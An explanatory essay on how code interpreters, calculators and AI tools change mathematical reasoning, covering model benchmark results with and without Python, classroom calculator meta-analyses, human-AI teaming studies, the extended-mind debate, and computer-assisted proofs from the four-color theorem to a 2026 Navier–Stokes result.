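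Mixing text-only examples into the training largely repaired this. After further training, the final models reasoned in text about as well as the originals, or better, on most tests, so turning Python off no longer put them at an unfair disadvantage. The table shows the gains from the training and from the tool separately. The two models have about 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, the stored numbers that training adjusts.

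| Model and test | Original, text only | Trained, text only | Trained, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, average of five tests | 58.2% | 61.7% | 72.2% |
| 4B, BeyondAIME | 54.3% | 58.5% | 71.3% |
| 4B, APEX 2025 | 2.8% | 5.6% | 13.9% |
| 30B, average of five tests | 67.1% | 72.8% | 81.9% |
| 30B, BeyondAIME | 65.9% | 71.0% | 82.5% |
| 30B, APEX 2025 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |

On average, Python accounts for 10.5 points of the smaller model's 14-point gain and 9.1 of the larger model's 14.8. The text-only runs are unlikely to have scored lower just because they ran out of tokens, since the limit was 80,000. On BeyondAIME, the 30B model with Python scored 82.5%, compared with 76.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model working in text.

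These are averages over single attempts, so most of the gain could still come from slips that Python prevented. APEX, a collection of olympiad problems, is the exception, because the 30B model solved none of its problems in text. But all the APEX scores are multiples of one thirty-sixth, which suggests only a few dozen attempts, so that zero is much weaker evidence than a zero from 256 attempts at each problem.

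Frontier models make fewer mistakes without an interpreter, so having one may help them less on the same competition problems. They still benefit greatly when the calculation is long enough, as Claude Opus 4.8 did on Koplow and colleagues' longest puzzles, where its only tool was a code interpreter.

Scores "with tools" often include web search as well, as when Epoch AI tested Gemini 2.5 Deep Think through an app that offered both. A search engine widens what a model can answer by supplying facts it couldn't work out, as the first theorem describes. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested a 7B model with a search tool and no interpreter. Training the model to use the tool widened the range of questions it could answer when one search depended on the result of another, but not the range of pure reasoning problems it could solve. The study was small, with 200 training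 problems and only ten paragraphs to search, but it illustrates why a combined score can't show how much came from calculation.

### When the interpreter doesn't help

Giving a model an interpreter can lower its score. When Cheng and colleagues offered Python to two untrained Qwen3 models that already reasoned at length, one model's accuracy on BeyondAIME fell from 54% to 50% and the other's from 66% to 58%. The models almost never ran any code, so bad output can't have caused the drop. Something about being offered Python, such as the longer instructions, must have disrupted their reasoning.

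One of their examples shows how exact calculation can also hide a mistake. The problem was to count arrangements, treating symmetric ones as the same. The model reasoned in text and reached 2,420 ÷ 32, or 75.625, which can't be right because a count must be a whole number. It then ran one program to check. The program contained the same wrong assumptions and used integer division, which drops the remainder, so it printed 75, and the model gave that as its answer. The correct count was 88.

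Bai and colleagues found that such cases are common. Of their model's 615 wrong answers on 60 AIME problems, 36% came from attempts in which every program ran without an error. The model can at least see from a crash that something is wrong, and 39% of the correct answers came from attempts that included a crash. Code helped much less with geometry than with algebra, number theory or combinatorics. Solving a geometry problem often depends on setting up the right picture, and exact calculation from the wrong picture still gives a wrong answer.

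A model can also get stuck on its own programming errors. In *PRUNETIR* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B made an average of 14.6 failed attempts to run code when its final answer was wrong, compared with 2.0 when it was right. Harder problems could cause both the failures and the wrong answers. But the researchers also tested a system that deleted failed programs from the model's working text, made the model start afresh if it couldn't fix an error within two more turns, and told it to reason without code if that kept happening. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 62.1% to 72.7%, with about half as many uses of the interpreter. This suggests that the failures themselves, or the time the model wasted on them, caused some of the wrong answers.

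How much an interpreter helps also depends on the model using it. *ToolLibGen* (2025) reports that an interpreter alone did not always beat ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, but that tools already containing a useful method did help. Some of that improvement is due to whoever worked out the method.

### Three ways of using code

Lin and Xu read through their model's solutions and identified three patterns. In the simplest, the model has a method for solving the problem and uses the interpreter for the tedious part, such as a long series of coordinate calculations. This prevents calculation errors and fits the view of the interpreter as a calculator.

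In another pattern, the model reduces the problem to a search that a program can run. One problem asks how many pairs of whole numbers up to 100 allow a certain kind of polygon to exist. The model derived an equation that must have a solution in a given range for the polygon to exist, then wrote a program that tested all 10,000 pairs and counted 940. The model could not realistically have tested them all in text, so the interpreter made a new method practical.

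In the remaining pattern, the model uses code to explore. It tries small cases, looks for a regularity and tests its guess on more cases. Cheng and colleagues had another model label how their 30B model used code in problems it solved, and found that exploring and searching were more common than exact arithmetic. People could do the same experiments by hand, but so slowly that they would try far fewer.

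In a follow-up, Lin and Xu trained a version of the model to use code sooner. It first ran code after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000, and ran it 3.3 times per problem instead of 1.3, but its accuracy on the 2025 AIME didn't change. They consider this a successful change in how the model works, but the result also suggests that the number of experiments it ran in code wasn't limiting its accuracy.

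Lin and Xu's example of exploration has a more serious problem. The task is to find the largest number λ such that, for any positive coefficients, at least one of two related cubic polynomials has a root a + bi with |b| ≥ λ|a|. The model found that the simplest case gives √3, used code to compute roots in several other cases, and then produced an algebraic argument that √3 is the answer. Lin and Xu describe this last step as moving toward a rigorous proof.

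The answer is right, but the proof uses the false claim that every non-real root of the first polynomial has a ratio above √3. For example, z³ + 3z² + 3.01z + 1.01 has the required form, but two of its roots are −1 ± 0.1i, with a ratio of 0.1. A correct proof has to use both polynomials. The numerical experiments supported the answer, which may have made the bad argument look convincing.

### Right answers without proofs

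In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) describe a related failure they call tool-induced myopia. A model with an interpreter narrows its reasoning to what the interpreter can compute, and searches through examples where it should give a proof. They tested seven models on 1,000 competition problems for which GPT-5 judged Python useful but not sufficient. GPT-5 also checked pairs of solutions by the same model, one written with Python available and one without, for logical errors, unsupported assumptions, bad strategies and wrong arithmetic.

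| Model | Accuracy without Python | Accuracy with Python | Comparisons won by the Python version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 27.0% | 45.6% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% | 25.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 58.6% |
| Average | 37.8% | 43.3% | 47.6% |

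With Python, accuracy rose by 5.5 points on average, but the judge slightly preferred the tool-free solutions, choosing them 52.4% of the time. The judge preferred the Python solutions for only two models, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, which were also the two that gained most from Python. If relying on code generally damaged reasoning, Opus 4's reasoning should have been damaged most, since it ran code on 99.8% of the problems.

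The other measurements have weaknesses too. Solutions written with Python left out 48.8% of the steps in a reference solution, compared with 46.2% for solutions written without it, but a solution can also leave out steps because it takes a different valid route. A separate program for grading individual steps gave lower marks to the Python solutions. It also gave GPT-5 much lower marks than GPT-4.1, though GPT-5 solved more than twice as many problems, so the program's marks are a doubtful guide to quality. The judge's preference for tool-free solutions grew with the number of times a model ran code, but models probably run more code on harder problems, where any solution is more likely to have gaps.

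The researchers also read the ten most suspicious solutions from each model themselves and found the failure in 54% of them. This shows that the failure happens, but not how often, because they picked the solutions most likely to contain it.

One of their examples shows how close a search can come to a proof. The problem is to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. The integers 6 to 11 work, because 6 × 9 + 7 × 8 = 10 × 11. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran a program that tried all 15 ways of pairing the numbers for many starting points. The program found three sets, starting at 1, 2 and 6, and the model's answer was that the search "strongly suggests" there are no others.

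The model hadn't shown that its calculation covered every case, but the missing step is short. If the smallest number is n, the two products that are added together come to at least 2n² + 6n + 2, and the third product is at most (n + 4)(n + 5), or n² + 9n + 20. The two sides can be equal only if n is 6 or less, so only six starting points need checking, and the program's search completes the proof.

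Models can learn to argue their solutions somewhat better when they use code. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues added one sentence to GPT-4.1's prompt, telling it to treat the results of code only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically. The judge preferred the new solutions to the model's earlier Python solutions 52.7% of the time, though accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. They also trained the model on pairs of solutions with the same answer, one with a fuller derivation and one that relied on code. The judge preferred the trained model's solutions 58.2% of the time, and accuracy was 27.6%, slightly above the original 27.0%.

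## Do people reason better when a machine does the calculating?

The same question arose about people long before language models had calculating tools. In the spring and summer of 1957, the psychologist Licklider logged his own working hours to find out where a scientist's thinking time goes. He reports in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. Once, he wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, but no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. Making the results comparable took several hours of calculation, and then he saw what he needed to know in a few seconds.

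By Amdahl's law, a machine that did that 85% instantly would have let Licklider do the same work nearly seven times as fast. A calculator would have saved him much less, because he also spent a lot of time finding information and plotting graphs. A log of hours can't measure every effect of clerical work, though. Licklider noticed that he had often chosen problems according to how much of it they involved, so faster calculation might have changed which questions he asked.

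Licklider's log is weak evidence about other people because he was the only subject and decided for himself what counted as thinking. He admits that the sample was inadequate, and he found that his main activity was keeping records. The line between preparing to think and thinking also isn't clear, since someone plotting a graph by hand may notice an odd point.

Faster calculation wouldn't have helped Licklider much in 1960. He described a user who formulates a problem one day, spends the next with a programmer, and waits until the following week for the computer to spend five minutes assembling the program and 47 seconds running it. A computer a thousand times faster would have saved less than six minutes. Licklider wanted people to work with the machine directly. They would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while it did the routine work between their decisions. He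 expected machines to outdo people at most kinds of thinking eventually, and guessed that the partnership might last from 10 to 500 years before that happened.

### Calculators in the classroom

Schools have tested calculators on far more people. In a typical study, one group learned mathematics with calculators, another without them, and both took a test. Researchers report the effect size, which is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. An effect size of 0.2 would move an average student up to about the 58th percentile.

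*Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018) summarizes two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Hembree and Dessart (1986) covered 79 studies, and Ellington (2003) covered 54 more.

| What the test measured | Hembree and Dessart | Ellington |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation, without a calculator | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| Calculation, with a calculator | 0.64 | 0.41 |
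| Problem solving | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The large effects on calculation appear only when students have a calculator during the test, so they reflect the calculator more than the students' own skill. When tested without one, students who had learned with calculators did about as well as those who had learned without them, or slightly better. This is good evidence against the fear that calculators generally stop children from learning arithmetic.

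Hembree and Dessart found a small effect on problem solving in tests taken without calculators, so the effect isn't just due to the machine doing sums in the exam. Their figure leaves out two grades, which they reported separately. Perhaps students who spent less time on arithmetic in class had more time to practice deciding what to calculate.

*Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes* (Ellington, 2000), an earlier version of the 2003 analysis, separated some results by ability. With a calculator in the test, low-ability students gained 0.51 in computation, but the estimated effect on their problem solving was −0.14 (95% interval −0.38 to 0.11). The calculator helped them calculate correctly, but there was no sign that it helped them decide what to calculate. The problem-solving estimate is based on eight results, after Ellington excluded the most favorable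 one as an outlier. Including it would raise the simple average to slightly above zero, which is still no clear benefit.

Age matters too. In Hembree and Dessart's analysis, calculators lowered fourth-graders' scores on calculation without a calculator by 0.15. In a 2007 international comparison, nine- and ten-year-olds also scored lower in countries that let them use calculators freely than in countries that restricted or banned them, while 13- and 14-year-olds scored higher where use was free than where it was banned. Countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that calculators caused either difference.

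How teachers use calculators may matter more than whether they allow them. An English project gave children calculators throughout primary school but also taught them methods of mental arithmetic and expected them to decide when to use the machine. A follow-up study found that these children understood arithmetic better than a comparison group and used calculators less often. Because the project also changed the teaching, it doesn't isolate the effect of the calculator, but it does show that children can have one for years and still learn to calculate well.

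### Chess players with engines

Chess is a harder test because the machine can play the whole game without help. In 1998 Garry Kasparov drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in a match in which both could consult a computer. A month earlier, he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov says the machine had canceled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Two short matches prove little, but one would expect a shared calculator to narrow the gap between players who differ mainly in how well they calculate.

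A few years later, the website Playchess held "freestyle" tournaments, in which players could consult any computers and people they liked. Grandmasters entered the 2005 event with strong programs, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three computers. Kasparov credits their skill at getting the programs to examine the right positions deeply, which he thinks mattered more than a grandmaster's judgment about moves.

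In 2014, people working with chess programs still seemed to play better than programs alone. The writer Kevin Kelly reported that in a freestyle chess tournament that year, people working with programs won 53 games and programs alone won 42. These totals are hard to interpret without knowing how many games each side played.

Chess programs have improved greatly since then, so a person has fewer of their mistakes to correct. She can still recognize some positions that a program misjudges, such as a fortress, in which the weaker side has a defense that the stronger side can't break down. But if she overrules the program whenever she prefers another move, she will usually make its play worse.

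Correspondence chess, in which players may use programs and have days for each move, gives some idea of how much human guidance now adds. Most top-level games end in draws. Since both players have programs, this suggests that differences in how well the players guide them seldom decide a game. It doesn't show that a program would do equally well alone. A better test would be a match between a program and the same program guided by a person, on equal hardware and from unbalanced openings that make draws less likely.

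### When the machine offers a whole answer

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments on many tasks, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The two together did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with an effect size of 0.23.

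People and the AI system together outperformed either alone, by an average of 0.46, when the people were better than the AI system. When the AI system was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54.

Two of the three tasks in one experiment, which all used the same design, show how this can happen. When asked to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone, the AI system 73%, and people who saw the system's answers 69%. They would have done better by accepting every answer it gave. When asked to classify pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone, the system 73%, and the combination 90%. If people and the system made mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right about 95% of the time on the birds and 88% on the reviews. People who knew birds could evidently tell which answer to trust, but people who were poor at spotting fake reviews were also poor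 at spotting the system's errors.

Telling people how confident the AI system was, or showing them its explanation, made no significant difference on average. Combinations of people and AI did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as text or an image, than on tasks that involved choosing from a list. The average effect for creative tasks was positive (0.19), but it was based on only 34 results, and the true effect could easily be zero.

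These findings apply less well to calculators than they might seem to, because in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's output, while a calculator does only part of the job. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance, and those combinations beat the better of the two by 0.22 (interval −0.42 to 0.87). Vaccaro and colleagues also had to leave out tasks that either a person or a machine can't do alone. This excludes much of what calculators are used for, since a calculator can't solve a word problem until someone tells it what to calculate.

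The pattern has also appeared with a language model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024), 50 doctors diagnosed difficult cases. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors had no special training in using the model and might have gained more with practice.

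More recent evidence is less one-sided. In AppSci-Bench, people assisted by a model did better than an agent running on the same model on some tasks and worse on others. So people can still add something to a strong model on some work, but giving them the final decision doesn't reliably improve the result.

### Otto's notebook

Some philosophers would say that a calculator can be part of its user's mind rather than a separate tool. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players take about a second to turn a shape by 90 degrees in their imagination. Turning it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, and players often do this just to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that if a process would count as thinking when it happened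 in the head, it should also count as thinking when it happens on the screen.

Clark and Chalmers extend the argument to beliefs. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because his notebook serves as his memory.

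One objection is that people can lose a notebook or leave a calculator at home. Clark and Chalmers reply that occasional loss doesn't matter if the tool is reliably there when needed, and that brains are sometimes unavailable too, as when people are asleep or drunk. The philosopher Brie Gertler considers their claim about beliefs more contentious than their claim about processing, which covers calculators.

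Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) that being connected to a thinking process doesn't make something part of it. A pencil, for example, helps a mathematician think but doesn't itself think. They add that the marks in Otto's notebook have meaning only because people have agreed on what they stand for, while thoughts don't depend on such agreement. Human memory also has characteristic patterns that a notebook lacks, such as better recall of the first and last items on a list. Philosophers who take this side can still accept what *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* calls embedded cognition, the view that thinking depends heavily on tools but that tools aren't literally parts of the mind.

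Adams and Aizawa are right that a connection to a tool isn't enough to make it part of the mind. But Clark and Chalmers rely on more than a connection. They say Otto's notebook guides his actions as a memory would. The two sides mainly disagree about which similarities between the notebook and memory matter, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would settle this.

Otto can do the same things whether or not his notebook counts as part of his mind. Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin who has written 51st Street in his notebook by mistake. They say that the twin has a false belief, while their opponents could say that he has a wrong address in his notebook. Both expect him to end up on 51st Street. Similarly, what a person can do with a calculator doesn't depend on whether it counts as part of her mind, so an evaluator can state which tools she had without settling that question.

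Clark and Chalmers argue that the dispute is about more than words, because it affects what scientists study. A psychologist who accepts their view might study a Scrabble player and the tiles she rearranges as one system. There is good reason to study people together with their tools, but researchers could do so without deciding that the tiles are part of the player's mind.

The boundary between person and machine matters more for assigning credit. An examiner may ban calculators because students should be able to calculate alone, or allow them to test whether students can choose what to calculate. Generative AI makes credit harder to assign because it can supply that choice as well. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* points out that a model's reply may lead a student to reframe a problem or ask a new question. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended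 cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coin the word "midtended" for such work, which lies between carrying out one's own intention and extending one's mind with a tool.

Clark has since applied his view to these systems in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He argues that building thinking systems out of brains and other resources is basic to human nature, and that recognizing this should change how people see both the threats and the promise of AI. This is a fair reply to the objection that relying on a tool is unnatural. But a natural habit can still make people worse at things they care about, so one has to look at what happens to their skills.

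### Which skills fade?

The calculator studies mostly tested students soon after the lessons, so they provide little evidence about lasting loss of skill. Ellington found only four results on whether students kept their paper-and-pencil skills. The average effect was −0.14, with an interval from −0.39 to 0.11, which is compatible with a modest loss or with none. The harm was clearer for graphing calculators, which can plot equations. Students who had learned with them did worse at computation by hand, by 0.27, although adding two studies that found no effect would have made this result statistically insignificant.

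A tool that solves the whole problem can also take away practice in reasoning. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems than a control group without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without the chatbot. Another group used a version that, instead of answers, gave hints prepared with teachers. These students did 127% better than the control group in practice and about as well in the exam.

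The exam tested whether students could solve the problems, so the harm went beyond arithmetic. A student using a calculator still practices working out what to calculate, but one who asks a chatbot for the solution may practice neither that nor the arithmetic. But these students were still learning, so the experiment shows that they failed to gain a skill, not that they lost one they already had.

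Skilled adults may also lose abilities. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced an AI system that points out growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of examinations before the system was introduced, and in 22% of those they performed without it afterward. The study had no control group, so changes in workload or patients could explain some of the fall. It also measured a visual skill, so the result may not apply to reasoning or arithmetic.

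People can also learn from a machine and then do better on their own. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) used a Go program to judge millions of moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. The players made noticeably better moves, and tried more new ones, after programs became stronger than people. They had no program to help them during these games. Some of the improvement may come from memorizing the programs' moves, but players who only memorized would gain little once a game left familiar positions.

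Someone who always has a calculator can do without long division, but losing the ability to estimate is riskier because estimating is how people catch their own mistakes in using the machine. Suppose someone wants 47 × 86 but types 470 × 86 and gets 40,420. She will see that something is wrong if she knows that 50 × 90 is 4,500. Otherwise, she may trust the answer because the calculator never makes arithmetic errors. Language models sometimes give wrong answers for a similar reason, when they rely on a program that ran correctly on the wrong problem. Hodgen and colleagues recommend teaching students to estimate so that they can check the calculator's answers. Calculators might weaken this skill if students stop practicing it, or strengthen it if teachers make it part of using them. None of the 53 studies in Ellington's dissertation reported data on estimation.

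## What has machine calculation established that people could not?

A person can catch a mistyped multiplication by estimating the answer, but can't check a proof that depends on millions of calculations that way. Since 1976, mathematicians have accepted several theorems that nobody has proved without a computer.

### Nearly 2,000 maps

According to the four-color theorem, four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring countries always differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They supposed that some maps need five colors and considered one with as few countries as possible. They then drew up a list of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and showed that:

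- every such map contains at least one arrangement on the list;
- if a map contains one of them, a smaller map exists whose four-coloring can be turned into a four-coloring of the original.

The smaller map needs only four colors, so the original does too, which contradicts the assumption.

People devised the strategy, which goes back to a flawed proof by Alfred Kempe in 1879. Kempe's list had four entries: a country with two, three, four or five neighbors. His argument failed for five neighbors, and nobody noticed for 11 years. Appel and Haken used larger arrangements of countries to cover that case. They showed, largely by hand, that every map must contain at least one arrangement on their list, and used a computer to show that each arrangement could be shrunk. The largest arrangements sit inside a ring of 14 countries, which has about 200,000 essentially different colorings, and the program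 had to deal with all of them. The calculation took about 1,200 hours.

The computer's part of Appel and Haken's original proof of the four colour theorem may have been at least as reliable as the part done by hand. Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas, who published a simpler proof with 633 arrangements in 1997, wrote that as far as they knew, nobody had checked all of the part meant to be checked by hand.

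### Stacking oranges

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no packing of equal spheres fills more space than a grocer's pyramid of oranges, which fills about 74%. There are infinitely many ways to pack spheres, so a computer can't try them all. László Fejes Tóth suggested in 1953 that someone might reduce the problem to a finite calculation, and Thomas Hales did so, partly with his student Samuel Ferguson. Hales gave each cluster of neighboring spheres a score, chosen so that a packing could beat the pyramid only if some cluster scored above a certain limit. He sorted the clusters that might exceed the limit into about 5,000 types. Programs then ruled out every type by solving about 100,000 optimization problems. Because computers round numbers, the programs calculated an upper and a lower bound for each result.

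Hales announced his proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998. Twelve referees studied it for four years and reported that they were 99% certain it was right but couldn't certify the computer calculations. In 2003 Hales started a project to write out the whole proof in a form that software could verify. He and 21 colleagues finished in 2014, and checking one set of inequalities alone took about 5,000 processor-hours.

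### 200 terabytes

A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, in which the squares of the smaller two add up to the square of the largest. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek found that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be split into two groups so that neither contains a triple, but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. A single successful split proves the result for 7,824, and anyone with a laptop can check it. Proving the result for 7,825 requires ruling out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ possible splits, a number with 2,356 digits.

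No computer could check every split one at a time. But if 3 and 4 are in the same group, 5 must be in the other, and each such deduction eliminates a vast number of splits. The researchers chose how to express the problem in logic and how to divide it into a million smaller ones. The deductions took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced almost 200 terabytes of text. Someone reading 240 words a minute nonstop would need more than 250,000 years to finish it, and would find no explanation of why the limit is 7,824.

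### Playing chess endings backward

An endgame table gives the result, with perfect play, of every chess position with a few pieces. To make one, a program lists every checkmate and works backward. A position is a win if some move leads to a position the opponent loses, and a loss if every move leads to a position the opponent wins. When the program can find no more wins or losses, the remaining positions are draws. Working backward was a human insight, which Richard Bellman proposed in 1965, and the program does the rest by exhaustive calculation.

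There are about 15 million chess positions with a king and queen against a king and rook, counting those with either side to move. Grandmasters thought this endgame was an easy win for the queen. In the late 1970s Ken Thompson bet the American grandmaster Walter Browne that he couldn't win it within 50 moves against a program that defended perfectly, using a table of these positions. Browne started from a position that perfect play wins in 31 moves, and failed. After a few weeks of study he tried again from another position and captured the rook on the fiftieth move. He had learned enough from the calculation to win without it, though his play was still far from perfect.

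Tables have also corrected what experts believed. Since 1851, chess writers had thought that a knight could usually hold out against two bishops by reaching a certain defensive position. In 1983 Thompson's table showed that the bishops nearly always win, though it can take 66 moves. Tables now cover every seven-piece position, more than 400 trillion in all, and include a forced checkmate that takes 549 moves. Nobody has found a plan that would let a person remember those moves.

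### A conjecture found in the numbers

Calculation can also suggest what to prove. Around 1960, Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer used EDSAC 2, an early computer at Cambridge, to study elliptic curves, which are equations such as

y² = x³ − 5x

Some of these equations have finitely many solutions in whole numbers and fractions, while others have infinitely many. It is hard to tell which, but easy to count solutions in arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after dividing by a prime number *p*. For y² = x³ − x and *p* = 5, for example, seven of the 25 possible pairs (x, y) are solutions. Mathematicians add one more "at infinity" by convention, so the count, *N*ₚ, is eight.

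Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer suspected that equations with more ordinary solutions would tend to have higher counts. They multiplied together *N*ₚ/*p* for all the primes up to some number *X*, and found that the product seemed to grow like

C × (log X)ʳ

Here *C* is a constant and *r* is the number of independent solutions that can generate infinitely many others. Nobody has proved this in general. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute included a version of it among its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

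People decided what to count and had reason to expect a connection, but they would have struggled to see its exact form without far more counts than they could do by hand.

### Is a computer proof an experiment?

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that Appel and Haken had changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. A mathematician can normally read through a proof and check each step, but nobody could do this for the computer's part of Appel and Haken's proof. Mathematicians believed that part because they had evidence that the machine and its program were reliable, just as physicists come to trust an instrument. Tymoczko concluded that people know the four-color theorem partly by experiment.

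Tymoczko compared computers to Simon, an imaginary Martian genius whose colleagues accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. The record of computers is better understood than Simon's, but he thought this made their results good evidence, not a substitute for a proof.

Tyler Burge replied in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). He distinguishes what enables a person to know something from what justifies her belief. A reader needs her eyes to follow a proof, but her eyesight isn't part of what justifies her belief in the theorem. Burge also holds that, unless they have a reason for doubt, people may accept what a seemingly rational source tells them without first collecting evidence that the source is reliable. He extends this to computers, so on his view someone can learn a theorem from a machine and still know it as people know other mathematics, without relying on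 experiments.

Burge is right that using a physical object doesn't turn a proof into an experiment, or everyone who writes a proof on paper would be experimenting. But he allows us to trust a source only when we have no reason to doubt it, and programs often contain errors. When mathematicians worry about an error, they run another program on another machine and compare the results, which is much closer to what Tymoczko described. On either view, someone who learns of a serious bug in the program should become less confident of the theorem.

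### What a proof checker leaves to trust

A proof checker narrows the dispute. Every step of a formal proof must apply one of a small number of rules, and the checker tests whether it does. It doesn't matter whether a person, a search program or a language model found the steps. The part of a checker that applies the rules can be short enough for one person to read. In HOL Light, one of the checkers that Hales's project used, it takes up only a few hundred lines. Nobody then has to survey the proof in order to trust it, but people must still trust several other things:

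- the formal statement means what they think it means, including every definition it uses;
- the axioms are acceptable, and the proof contains no gaps (Lean, for example, lets authors write "sorry" where a proof is missing);
- the checker, the software it runs on and the hardware work properly.

Running a formal proof through separately written checkers reduces the risk that a bug lets an error through, because the checkers are unlikely to share the same bug. Only people who understand the subject can judge whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Checking the statement is usually far less work than reading the proof, though the definitions can be difficult.

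Georges Gonthier used a computer proof checker to verify the four-color theorem in 2005. Writing formal proofs was extremely tedious until very recently, as Cook (2026) points out in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*. Hales's team needed 11 years to formalize and verify the proof of the Kepler conjecture, while GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to do the same for a result that OpenAI announced in September 2026.

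A machine-checked proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked Astra to translate into Lean a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof used the false factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)². Astra returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean verified the theorem even though the original argument was wrong.

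### Ten thousand agents and a vortex

The result that Astra formalized concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u − Δu + ∇p = f

∇ · u = 0

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure and *f* any outside force, and the second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. One of the Millennium Prize Problems is whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can when a smooth force acts on the fluid. This settles alternatives C and D of the four in the official problem. The alternatives with no outside force remain open, as *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) notes.

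In the proof, a fluid starts at rest and develops a vortex that spirals inward, shrinks and stretches. If the breakdown comes at time 1, the highest speed at a slightly earlier time *t* is at least

c × (1 − t)^(−(1 + δ)/2)

where *c* is a positive constant and δ is a positive number below 1/200. Each time the remaining time shrinks to a hundredth, this minimum speed rises by slightly more than a factor of ten.

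Lei and Ren (2026) explain the construction in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, Parts I and II. On its own, the collapsing vortex would need a force that also grew without limit, so the construction adds rapid ripples to the flow. A ripple shaped like a cosine averages zero, but its square averages one-half. Because the transfer of momentum in a fluid depends on products of velocities, the ripples can supply the missing momentum without changing the average velocity much. They leave small errors, which repeated corrections reduce until the remaining force is smooth.

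This proof consists of formulas and estimates that a mathematician can follow, whereas Appel and Haken's depends on a long list of cases that a program eliminated. The agents that found it could run code, but OpenAI doesn't say how much they used it. About 10,000 agents reasoned in parallel for 88 hours, sent one another 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. If all of them ran throughout, each wrote about 41 tokens a second, and a single agent at that rate would have needed about a century to write as much.

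OpenAI's staff also steered the search. They gave different versions of the problem to different groups, moved agents onto the problem after a success with a related one, and used another AI system to pass useful findings between groups. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) puts the computing cost at roughly $6 million to $10 million.

People might well have solved the problem without these agents. The mathematician Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone expected it to be the next Millennium Prize Problem to be solved. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who also used AI tools, had already solved a related problem for fluids without viscosity. Buckmaster believes OpenAI knew about their approach. OpenAI denies seeing their work before they published it, but can't rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve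 its models. It is therefore uncertain how much of the insight originated with the agents.

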